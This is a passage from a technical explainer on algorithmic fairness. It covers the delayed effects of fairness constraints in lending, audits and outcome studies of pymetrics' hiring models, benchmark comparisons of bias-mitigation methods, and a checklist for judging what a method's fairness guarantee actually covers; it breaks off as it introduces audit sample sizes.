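In a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, Black and white borrowers with the same score repaid at different rates. Liu and colleagues, who analyzed the sample, note that this could be because the score is less accurate for one group. They also prove that a lender that underestimates a group's scores will approve too few of the group's members. A constraint that raises the group's approval rate is then more likely to help.

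### Effects after the decision

A fairness guarantee usually covers only the decision, not its later effects on people. In a model of lending, Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds.

Suppose the disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first:

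| Applicants approved | Chance of repaying among those added | Expected score change for each borrower added | Average change across the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | +52.5 | +15.8 |
| 50 | 75% | +18.8 | +19.5 |
| 100 | 40% | −60.0 | −10.5 |

If a default costs the lender four times what it earns on a repaid loan, lending is profitable only when the chance of repaying is above 80%. Without a fairness constraint, the lender would approve 30 people in the group. A constraint that raises this number to 50 helps the group. At 57 or more approvals, the group gains less than it would without the constraint, and at 83 or more its average score falls. Demographic parity could require any of these numbers, depending on how many people the lender approves in the other group.

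In a simulation using credit scores from 2003, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan. Equal opportunity had about the same effect as lending without a fairness constraint. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither constraint lowered the average. The repayment rates come from real data, but the score changes (+75 for repayment and −150 for default) are assumed, so these results don't show what would have happened to actual borrowers.

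Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose each group has 100 applicants. In the disadvantaged group, 30 have a 95% chance of repaying and 70 have a 10% chance. In the other group, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 60% chance. A lender with the 80% cut-off approves 30 people in the disadvantaged group and 50 in the other. These approvals cover 80% of the applicants who would repay in the disadvantaged group, but only 60% in the other. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise these rates is to give the disadvantaged group fewer loans.

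Liu and colleagues also describe a more direct approach. The lender chooses the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. This requires a reliable model of how loans affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* instead applies a Seldonian test to the later effects, which requires records of what happened to people after earlier decisions.

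Liu and colleagues' model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. Over several rounds, each year's lending decisions change the scores and debts of the next year's applicants, so a guarantee based on the old records may no longer apply.

### Subgroups inside protected groups

A small gap between women and men can hide large differences among women. Suppose a model approves these shares of four equally large groups:

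| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 30% | 70% |
| 30 and over | 70% | 30% |

The model approves 50% of women, men, younger people and older people alike. It satisfies demographic parity exactly for sex and for age, but the approval rates of women and men in the same age group differ by 40 percentage points. A bound on the average also guarantees little for any one subgroup. The lender approves 43% of group 2, and it could do so while refusing everyone in a subgroup that makes up the other 57%.

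The lender can get a guarantee for subgroups by testing each one separately, but it has to choose them in advance and have enough data for each. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. With 2,000 people in each and an overall failure probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.042 for each approval rate, slightly wider than the 0.033 for only two groups. The main difficulty is rare combinations, since the margin for one with only 100 people is 0.19.

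### The pymetrics case

The vendor pymetrics built hiring models for many employers. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model used the results to recommend them for a job or not. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms" to comply with federal rules.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics made these models. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on data from high-performing employees in the role, usually 50 to 100 people, and from players in its own database. It then tested the model on a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 people from the same database, with equal numbers from each protected group. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, pymetrics retrained the model, and if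 no version passed, it released none.

This test used a fixed cut-off and had no finite-sample guarantee, because it didn't state a failure probability or correct for repeated attempts. But with roughly 2,000 people in each racial group, the standard error of the impact ratio would be about 0.03, so sampling error alone is unlikely to hide a large disparity in the database.

Wilson and colleagues audited the process in 2020. They examined the source code and the records of seven completed models, one of which pymetrics had heavily customised for a client. They found that the code tested the four-fifths rule correctly and didn't use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the employee data, but failed. A data scientist could still have uploaded an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by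 a colleague.

Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, which paid for the audit, although the university received the money before delivering the findings. The audit didn't cover combinations of race and sex or the company's later tests on real applicants. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountability done well.

Bommasani and colleagues later summarised the audit as finding that the seven models "were constrained to avoid adverse impact during training". The audit itself describes testing the models after training and retraining any that failed. The difference matters because such a test establishes a model's impact ratio only for people like those in the test data.

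#### What happened to applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

But each employer hires for particular positions, and federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. Suppose a vendor recommends 60% of Black and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group sends half its applications to each kind of job, the overall rates are 50% and 55%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.91, while the ratio for the finance jobs is 0.67.

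Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

With hundreds of tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values of the N tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/N. The first k results count as significant. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at or below 5%. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm.

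| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The last column uses the corrected results. About a tenth of the positions tested had adverse impact against Black applicants, but these positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

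Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to these positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.70%.

Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the problem. Among the occupational groups, the average impact ratio was below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering, and each of those two averages covers ten positions or fewer. Audits that follow the official guidance for New York City's audit law also appear to combine data from different positions and employers.

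#### Missing data and combined groups

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants are 10.62% of the 772 that had enough data on race to test, out of 1,746 in total. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for it. If none of the untested positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, the share across all positions would be 4.7%. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the positions and applicants affected, which is likely, but the data can't show whether adverse impact was more or less common among the untested positions.

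The results for combinations of race and sex were worse in some respects. Only 1.75% of positions showed adverse impact against women as a whole, but 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own combination of race and sex. Part of the increase occurs because the most selected group tends to have a higher rate when there are more groups, which lowers the other groups' impact ratios. The average impact ratio also fell for white applicants, from 0.96 to 0.91 for women and 0.92 for men.

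#### A possible cause

In the audit, Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics tested its models as it said it did. In the later study, Bommasani and colleagues measured how the models affected real applicants, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

One possible cause of the difference is that pymetrics trained its models on employees and profiles from its database and tested them on a balanced sample from the same database, not on the people who applied for each job. A model might recommend 50% of white people and 42% of Black people in the database, an impact ratio of 0.84. If the Black applicants for a particular job have slightly different game results and the model recommends only 38% of them, the ratio falls to 0.76. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this explanation and had no access to the company's development process.

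If this is the cause, adjusting for the mix of groups wouldn't help, because the distribution within a group has changed. Shifty's weights would work only if a recorded attribute, such as age or country, explained the difference. Otherwise, pymetrics would have to test each model on applicants for the job the model is used for. The company told the auditors that it did this after releasing a model.

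Such tests can detect large disparities, but the samples are often too small for a useful guarantee. The average position received 2,404 applications. If 3.6% came from applicants who reported being Black, as in the full dataset, that is about 86 people. For a group of that size, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.16 for the approval rate.

#### Repeated rejection by related models

A fairness guarantee for each model also doesn't limit how often several models reject the same person. pymetrics, which used games to assess job applicants, let them play only once every 330 days and reused their results for different jobs. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation for any of them. Whatever the number of applications, people received no recommendations more often than they would have if the decisions had been independent.

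Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison using an earlier study, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of repeated rejection was consistent with the companies deciding independently.

The researchers also ran 495 pymetrics models on a random sample of 939 applicants. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But when they simulated applications to jobs related to those each person had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

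Some of this similarity may be justified, since a person unsuitable for one job may also be unsuitable for similar ones. The data contain no independent measure of how well the applicants would have done the work, so they can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

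## How methods with and without proofs compare in experiments

A lender choosing a method needs to know how it performs in practice as well as what has been proved about it. Several large studies have compared methods with and without proofs on the same data, but most measure the average trade-off between accuracy and disparity. Few count how often a method exceeds a disparity limit set in advance.

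### Threshold adjustment against other methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models to test whether any method beats setting a separate threshold for each group. They used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and a medical survey of about 49,000 people. They combined four ordinary types of model with five mitigation methods, including both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' method, and trained 50 models with random settings for each combination. They measured violations of equalized odds between racial groups, running each census task once with four groups and once with two.

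Earlier comparisons often put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage. Researchers usually required it to remove the whole gap but let competing methods leave some of it, and the competitors sometimes started from a better model. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 0.20, and a model trained under a constraint is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.05. Cruz and Hardt first "unprocess" the constrained model by keeping its scores and choosing new thresholds that maximize its accuracy. If the constrained model then reaches only 81%, the ordinary model has better scores, and adjusting its thresholds to a gap of 0.05 should give more than 80% accuracy.

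In all 11 experiments, the most accurate model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' theorem that threshold adjustment is nearly optimal when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Hardt co-invented threshold adjustment, but Cruz helped develop FairGBM, one of the methods it matched or beat. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for the impact ratio on the Adult dataset: decision rules based on an ordinary logistic regression clearly outperformed a method that trains for accuracy and fairness together.

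The result has limits. Separate thresholds require using the applicant's group at decision time, which the law often forbids. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were so wide that a better method could have gone unnoticed. None of the data were images or text. The theorem behind threshold adjustment also assumes a known distribution. This assumption nearly holds when more than 100,000 records are available for setting the thresholds, as in the census tasks, but it doesn't hold for a lender with only 300 records.

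### Decisions or scores

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on six datasets with seven fairness measures, averaging over five random seeds with different data splits. The ranking of the methods depended on whether a model had to produce a decision or a score.

In predicting public health insurance coverage, an unmitigated model was 78.8% accurate. Defrance and colleagues limited how far the rate of positive decisions for any combination of attributes, such as sex and race, could be from the overall rate. At the strictest limit, which still allowed a rate 50% below the overall one, Cruz and Hardt's threshold software was 78.3% accurate and Agarwal and colleagues' method was 72.3% accurate. At least seven of the other eight methods had no setting that met this limit.

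When a human makes the final decision, the model has to supply scores instead of decisions. Both methods then had an AUROC of about 70%, compared with 81.2% for the unmitigated model, because they output yes-or-no answers, which can't rank two approved applicants. A penalty method from the fairret library kept an AUROC of 81.2% at every limit, but the method has no proved bound on the remaining gap.

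The type of underlying model may also matter. Defrance and colleagues used neural networks. On the same insurance task, Cruz and Hardt found that Agarwal and colleagues' method was one of the two best training methods when combined with boosted trees.

Most studies measure accuracy against labels that may themselves be biased. Defrance and colleagues also trained models on people's guesses about which of 856 students would succeed, and tested them on the students' real results. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the real results. The methods with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the guesses did worse on the real results. This is only one small dataset, but it suggests that the usual comparisons can overstate how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer.

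### Variation between splits and seeds

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets to compare penalties and adversarial methods. They first trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset, with a new split and random seed each time. The table shows the averages and standard deviations for four of the datasets, with gaps between women and men:

| Data | Records | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
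|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (ACS) | 195,665 | 82.3% ± 0.1 | 0.091 ± 0.003 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 85.4% ± 0.3 | 0.167 ± 0.007 | 0.079 ± 0.029 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 67.1% ± 0.8 | 0.134 ± 0.025 | 0.115 ± 0.047 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 75.4% ± 2.0 | 0.074 ± 0.044 | 0.027 ± 0.018 |

On German Credit, an unmitigated model could easily have a demographic parity gap of 0.03 on one split and 0.12 on another. A researcher who tested that model on the second split and a useless method on the first could report that the method had removed three-quarters of the gap. Even on Adult, the equal opportunity gap varies widely between splits, because few women in the data earn more than $50,000.

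With mitigation, fairness also varied more than accuracy during training on tabular data and images. A stronger penalty usually reduced the gap between groups, but adversarial debiasing showed no consistent trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Han and colleagues concluded that HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, offered the best trade-off overall.

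### The effect of tuning

Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024) reran part of this benchmark in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, using the same code to test seven methods on seven tabular datasets. They tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture on each dataset. On Adult, HSIC performed best with Han and colleagues' settings, but two other penalties, DiffDP and Prejudice Remover, did as well or better with other settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that usually performed best failed to train properly, while two adversarial methods did well.

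HSIC was also not clearly the best on COMPAS or German Credit. It estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a batch, and the batches for these small datasets were small. Averaging over mostly large datasets had hidden this weakness.

When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best runs of each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset. Those runs had the luckiest random seeds as well as the best settings, so a lender that tunes once should expect worse results. Still, the result shows that a small advantage in a benchmark may come from the settings instead of the method.

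Methods with similar average results can still treat individuals differently. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose prediction changed between models of similar accuracy. On the Adult dataset, this share was 17% for ordinary training, 30% for DiffDP and 47% for adversarial debiasing.

### Health records and images

More recent comparisons also found that no method was best overall. In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) applied 12 methods from the AIF360 and Fairlearn toolkits to seven healthcare datasets, using six types of model and 11 fairness measures. They counted a measure as satisfied if the disparity was below 0.15.

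On records of diabetes patients from US hospitals, models satisfied at least 9 of the 11 fairness measures without mitigation. On data about Alzheimer's disease, one model satisfied all 11 on average across the test folds, but only 5 once Criscuolo and colleagues took the standard deviation into account. The pre-processing method that improved this model's fairness most reduced its accuracy from 83.7% to 71.4%. Predicting that nobody has the disease would be right about 65% of the time. Prejudice Remover improved several measures and kept accuracy at 82.8%.

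*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares 13 methods with ordinary training on photos of faces. On the CelebA dataset, nine of the 13 scored worse on equalized odds than ordinary training, some only slightly. A penalty on the gap raised the score by 12 points on CelebA but by only half a point on UTKFace, where ordinary training already scored 97.6 out of 100.

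### Why averages and old datasets are weak evidence

If a method narrows the gap by 0.10 on nine datasets and widens it by 0.10 on a tenth, its average improvement is 0.08. That average doesn't establish whether the method will narrow or widen the gap on a new dataset. It also doesn't limit how large the remaining gap can be. For example, a gap of 0.30 that shrinks by 0.08 is still 0.22.

Testing on more datasets would help if researchers drew them at random from all the cases where people might use the method. Even then, a method that met its limit on ten out of ten datasets could still fail on up to 26% of others, at 95% confidence. In practice, researchers choose public, familiar datasets. Cruz and Hardt's five census tasks, for example, all come from the same survey in the same year.

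The most familiar datasets have further problems. Adult contains census data from 1994, and researchers have prepared it in so many ways that Han and colleagues found reported accuracies 17 percentage points apart. People have also tested methods on Adult for years, so some methods probably suit it better than they suit new data.

Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found biased measurements in it and inputs that reveal the outcome. Predictions from models trained on COMPAS are also unusually arbitrary. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, ordinary models of similar accuracy disagreed about 93% of the people in it. Cruz and Hardt also rejected German Credit, which is small and dates from 1973 to 1975. Errors in how it encodes people's details make it impossible to recover their sex, so any gap it shows between women and men means little.

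Newer datasets can still be poor tests of bias mitigation. With two racial groups, the most accurate model had an equalized odds violation below 0.01 on two of the five census tasks before any adjustment, so almost any method would look fair on those tasks.

### How often methods exceed their limits

The large comparisons report average gaps and trade-offs, so they can't show whether methods with theorems exceed their fairness limits less often than methods without them. Developers of methods with theorems have tested this by repeating the whole procedure on many samples.

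In such tests, FRG, FARE and Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian classifiers usually stayed within their tolerances. Luo and colleagues tested four methods without a finite-sample guarantee, and these often exceeded their tolerances. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) reports experiments on the Adult dataset with tolerances between 0.01 and 0.05. Its method stayed within the tolerance as often as the user asked, for example 90% or 95% of the time. Enforcing the tolerance only on the training sample succeeded less often, but with a slightly lower error rate.

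In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, a method with a guarantee never returned a model that broke the limits on later effects, while Fairlearn and two other methods always did. This comparison is less informative because those three methods weren't designed to control later effects.

Methods with theorems don't always keep unfairness low in experiments. When Li and colleagues tested Celis and colleagues' meta-algorithm on the Adult dataset, the 95th percentile of its equal opportunity gap was above 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues' method often exceeded its limit in Thomas and colleagues' experiments with small samples. Most of the methods that kept to their limits included a margin for sampling error, calculated on records not used in training.

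All these tests also drew training and test data from the same population, as the theorems assume. The results support the claim that the guarantees hold under those conditions, but they don't show that the methods with proofs would break fewer fairness limits after a recession or a change in who applies.

### The case for heuristic methods

Heuristic methods can be used in many more situations than methods with proofs. They can train image models, produce scores for a human decision-maker and change how a language model writes. The fairret penalties work with all seven fairness measures in *ABCFair* and can handle sex, age and race at once.

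Methods without proofs can also be used on datasets that are too small for a useful guarantee. One of Criscuolo and colleagues' datasets describes 878 patients with sepsis or a related condition, of whom about 35 (4%) died. FaiREE needs 72 people with the relevant outcome in each group to guarantee an equal opportunity gap of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. A hospital with these records can't get that guarantee, but it can still use a method without a proof to try to make its model fairer.

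A fairness guarantee may reduce accuracy. With 1,000 records, the method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* was 83% accurate, while its competitors were more than 90% accurate. Part of this loss comes from protecting against an unlucky sample, which most users will never have.

Some users also want the best trade-off they can get between accuracy and disparity, rather than a fixed limit on disparity. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the recorded protected attribute in some training records and searches through many versions of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. It returns a set of models with different trade-offs, and the user picks one. In 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, it made ordinary models significantly fairer with little effect on the quality of their predictions. Such a user may value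 reducing disparity from 0.20 to 0.06 more than a proof that it is below 0.15.

Finally, supporters of heuristics can point out that a 95% guarantee no longer applies when the applicant population changes or the labels are wrong. A method that does well on many kinds of data might then be safer, although the benchmarks provide little evidence of this either.

### When exceeding the limit is costly

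The strongest argument for methods with guarantees is that a lender uses the result of a single run, which can be much worse than the average. Suppose a heuristic leaves an average gap of 0.04 but exceeds the lender's limit of 0.10 in 20% of runs, while a method with a guarantee leaves an average gap of 0.07 and exceeds the limit in 2% of runs. The heuristic is better on average, but if exceeding the limit costs $5 million in legal claims, its expected cost is $1 million, compared with $100,000 for the other method. The lender should then choose the method with the guarantee unless the loss of accuracy costs more than $900,000.

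The same reasoning applies to harm that money can't easily repair, such as withholding medical treatment from patients who need it. It also applies to a regulator that oversees 100 lenders, since the regulator could expect 20 breaches if the lenders used the heuristic and two if they used the method with the guarantee.

With enough data, a method's failure probability can be lowered with little loss in predictive performance. Luo and colleagues varied FRG's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.15 and found at most a marginal difference in how well later models predicted. Tightening the tolerance usually reduces performance more than lowering the failure probability does, and experiments can't show which tolerance is right.

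Experiments also can't establish whose results should change. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image and text models in which mitigation methods narrowed gaps by making predictions worse for the best-off group without helping the worst-off. This can also happen when a method has a proved bound on the gap.

For many classifiers, the lender can combine both approaches by training with whichever heuristic works best on its data and then testing the finished model on held-out records. If it has too few records for the test or can't say which population the model will serve, no method can offer a useful guarantee, and the lender has to decide whether an unproved improvement is enough to justify using the model.

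## How a practitioner can tell what a method guarantees

Before a lender relies on a method, it needs to know whether the method comes with a proof and what the proof covers. The method's name rarely settles this, but five steps usually do:

1. Find the theorem, if there is one. Write down which disparity it limits, what the limit is and which random events its probability refers to.
2. Decide whether the limit applies to the training data, to the population or only to a surrogate.
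3. List the assumptions. Sort them into those the lender can check, those it can make true by design and those it must take on trust.
4. Compare the software with the algorithm in the theorem.
5. Test the deployed model on fresh data.

### Finding the theorem and reading it

The wording of a method's description gives a first clue. "Encourages", "promotes", "reduces", "mitigates", "improves" and "aims to" usually signal a heuristic, because none of them states a limit on the disparity that remains. AIF360, for example, describes adversarial debiasing as a way to "reduce an adversary's ability" to determine the protected attribute.

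The clue isn't reliable, though. The same developers say only that Celis and colleagues' meta-algorithm returns a classifier "optimized w.r.t." a fairness measure, although that method has a theorem. Stronger words can also mean less than they seem to. "Exactly" may apply only to the training data, and "empirical" nearly always does.

The lender should copy the formula for the disparity as well as its name. In *Bias Mitigation Methods*, Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) calculate the true positive rate as the share of positive classifications that are correct, which most papers call precision. In the lender's original table, 96 of the 120 approved applicants in group 1 would repay, as would 28 of the 43 in group 2. That formula gives a gap of 0.15, whereas the equal opportunity gap is 0.10.

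Notation can help a practitioner tell whether a guarantee applies to the sample or the population, because in many papers a hat over a symbol marks an estimate from the data. Agarwal and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee. Their first theorem limits how many rounds their training game needs on the training data, and their second limits the fairness violation in the population. If a theorem's formula contains average scores or a loss instead of decisions, the theorem probably concerns a surrogate.

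### Sorting the assumptions

These are some common assumptions and what the lender can do about each:

| Assumption | Kind | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each group has enough people with the relevant label | Can check | Count them |
| The training game is close to equilibrium | Can check in part | Read the gap that the software reports, which is only as good as the solver |
| A useful model can meet all the constraints together | Can check in part | See whether the trained model still beats a constant prediction |
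| The score model and the thresholds use separate records | By design | Split the data before training |
| The final classifier makes random choices | By design | Keep the random draws in the deployed system |
| The method tests a fixed number of candidates | By design | List them before looking at the test data |
| Future applicants come from the same population | Trust | Compare new applicants with old ones, which can reveal a change but can't rule one out |
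| The recorded outcomes are correct | Trust | Ask independent assessors to check a random sample |
| The adversary is the best possible one | Trust | Try stronger adversaries, which can only disprove the assumption |

A guarantee is only as reliable as its unchecked assumptions. A failure probability of 5% doesn't include the chance that one of those assumptions is false.

### Comparing the code with the theorem

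The software may differ from the algorithm that the theorem covers in its solver, random choices, use of data and default settings. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which is based on Hardt and colleagues' threshold adjustment, is a good example of the last three differences.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer is designed to satisfy the chosen fairness criterion exactly, but it can do so only on the records used to choose the thresholds. By default, it also trains the underlying model on those records. If a flexible model memorises them and scores every good borrower close to 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives both groups a true positive rate of 100%. That leaves no gap to correct, even if the gap among future applicants is large. To avoid this, the lender can train the model on one part of its data, then set prefit to True and choose the thresholds on another part.

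Matching error rates exactly across groups usually requires random decisions too. In an example with hospital patients, Fairlearn's developers enforce equalized odds across racial groups. The resulting rule ignores the model's score for 44.5% of Asian patients and gives them a positive prediction with probability 0.511. If a developer replaces these random predictions with a fixed rule before deployment, equalized odds may no longer hold even on the training data.

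Default settings also change between versions. Until version 0.10 of Fairlearn, ThresholdOptimizer started from yes-or-no predictions unless the user asked for scores. It now uses scores where the model provides them, so the same line of code can produce different decisions after an update. Version 0.13 added a tolerance setting, which isn't available for equalized odds. The lender should record which version it used.

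### A method with a theorem: exponentiated gradient

Fairlearn implements Agarwal and colleagues' training method under the name exponentiated gradient, after the rule that updates the weights on the fairness constraints. AIF360's version wraps Fairlearn's code, so a practitioner can check both implementations at once.

The theorem assumes an exact solver and limits how far each group's approval rate in the population can be from the overall rate. The limit can fail with some probability, which is taken over the random draw of training data. The approval rates are averages over the random choice of a model for each applicant.

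Fairlearn's documentation gives a simpler limit, which concerns the training data. It puts the constraint violation at no more than

2 × (eps + best_gap)

where best_gap measures how far the game was from equilibrium. The setting eps once served as both the tolerance and the basis for the cap on the prices. Since version 0.5.0 it has set only the cap, and a separate setting, difference_bound, sets the tolerance. Suppose the lender chooses a difference_bound of 0.05 and leaves eps at 0.01. If best_gap is close to zero, the documented limit is 0.02, yet the constraint itself allows a group to be 0.05 from the overall rate. The formula is still correct if "violation" means only the excess over difference_bound, but a user could easily misread it.

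The proof gives a clearer limit. In an older copy of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, the cap on the prices is 1/eps. With that cap, each group's distance from the overall rate on the training data is at most

difference_bound + eps × (1 + 2 × best_gap)

With the Fairlearn default of 0.01 for both settings, this is just over 0.02, so the gap between two groups can be just over 0.04.

If the game hasn't converged after the default 50 rounds, the code keeps the best mixture so far. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the settings, but poor convergence mainly puts accuracy at risk. A best_gap of 0.10 adds only 0.002 to the limit on the distance, but it allows an error rate up to 20 percentage points above the best achievable. These figures assume an exact solver, so measuring the violation directly on the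 training data is safer.

To bound the violation for future applicants, the lender has to add the theorem's allowance for sampling error to the violation on its training data. Suppose it trains on 80% of the Adult data, about 39,000 records, a third of them describing women. For a total failure probability of 5%, the allowance is about 0.05 even if the model can't fit random labels at all. With a standard estimate for a linear model with 104 inputs, the allowance rises to about 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The lender can still report the violation on its training data, but it needs a separate test before it can claim anything about the population.

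### A method without a stated bound: adversarial training

Fairlearn's *Mitigations* states that all the algorithms it lists provide "mathematical guarantees" on how close they can bring some measure of unfairness to zero. The list includes adversarial training.

Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* explains how the model and its adversary train against each other, but it gives no bound on the remaining gap and lists no assumptions under which one would hold. The user can set a weight, alpha (1.0 by default), but not a tolerance or a failure probability.

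A theorem about an ideal adversary also wouldn't cover the default settings, which use a single pass through the data and an adversary with no hidden layers. For demographic parity, this adversary is a linear predictor whose only input is the model's score. Even if the score doesn't help the adversary predict the group at all, this shows only that the groups have equal mean scores, which, as with surrogate constraints, still allows a large demographic parity gap.

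Results can vary widely, even in Fairlearn's own examples. In *Basics & Model Specification of AdversarialFairness*, a model trained for demographic parity on the Adult dataset predicted a low income for 97.9% of women and 48.5% of men. That gap of 49 percentage points is almost three times the 17 points that Han and colleagues found for ordinary models on the same dataset.

A tuned version in Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* did much better. It stops training once the gap is below 0.03, accuracy is above 80% and the model doesn't make the same prediction for nearly everyone. The gap was 0.0035 when training stopped, but 0.033 on the test data. An older version of the same example, with the same network sizes and alpha schedule, ended up predicting low income for 74% of women and 87% of men, a gap of 0.127 in the opposite direction. A lender could still use this method, but any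 guarantee would have to come from testing the finished model.

### Common methods and their guarantees

| Method | Proved result | Conditions | How ordinary use breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold adjustment (Hardt and colleagues) | Exact equality of the chosen rates | Known distribution, group known at decision time, random choices where needed | Small samples; one dataset for both model and thresholds |
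| FaiREE | Population gap within α, with probability at least 1 − δ | Independent draws, separate records, minimum group sizes | Undivided δ when choosing among many candidates |
| Hou and Zhang's method | Population gap within α, with probability at least 1 − δ | Fixed score model, the theorem's safety margin | A smaller margin, because the proved one needs too much data |
| Exponentiated gradient | Each group's distance from the overall rate within a tolerance plus an allowance for sampling error | Exact solver, random mixture, limited model flexibility | Ordinary solvers, flexible models, a fixed random seed |
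| Grid search | No bound for the single model it picks | – | Users assume that the mixture's theorem applies |
| Linear surrogate constraints | Similar mean scores on the training data | The solver satisfies the constraint | Users treat it as a limit on the gap in decisions |
| Seldonian algorithms | Probability of at most δ of returning a model that exceeds α | Independent test records, one test, a valid bound | Repeated attempts; t-tests on small groups; retraining after the test |
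| Reweighing | Group and label independent in the weighted data | All combinations of group and label present | Users treat it as a claim about predictions |
| Disparate impact remover | Equal approval rates for any model that uses one repaired attribute | Full repair, known distributions and groups | Several attributes, partial repair |
| FARE | A limit on the demographic parity gap of every later model | Independent draws, models that see only the representation | Customers add other data |
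| FRG | A limit on the demographic parity gap of every later model | Best possible adversary | A trained adversary, which may be weaker |
| LEACE | No linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess | Known means and covariances | Nonlinear models, decisions with a threshold, new data |
| Fairify, FairQuant | Same decision when only the protected attribute changes, for the inputs they certify | The proof covers the exact network in use | Changes to the network after the proof; users treat it as a limit on group gaps |
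| Tunable penalties, reject-option classification, prompting | No useful bound on the remaining gap | – | – |

The methods in the last row can still reduce disparities. In a ten-person example in *Post-processing Algorithms*, reject-option classification changes the selection rates from 6/6 for citizens and 1/4 for non-citizens to 4/6 and 3/4. The gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.08 and then favors non-citizens. But the rule in the example fixes only which scores count as uncertain, so the remaining gap depends on who has those scores.

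### How many people an audit needs

The final test should cover the whole deployed system, including its thresholds, its random draws and any changes staff make to its decisions. The test records must be new to the system and represent the people it will serve. If the sample is too small, the test can easily miss a large gap between groups.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of people:

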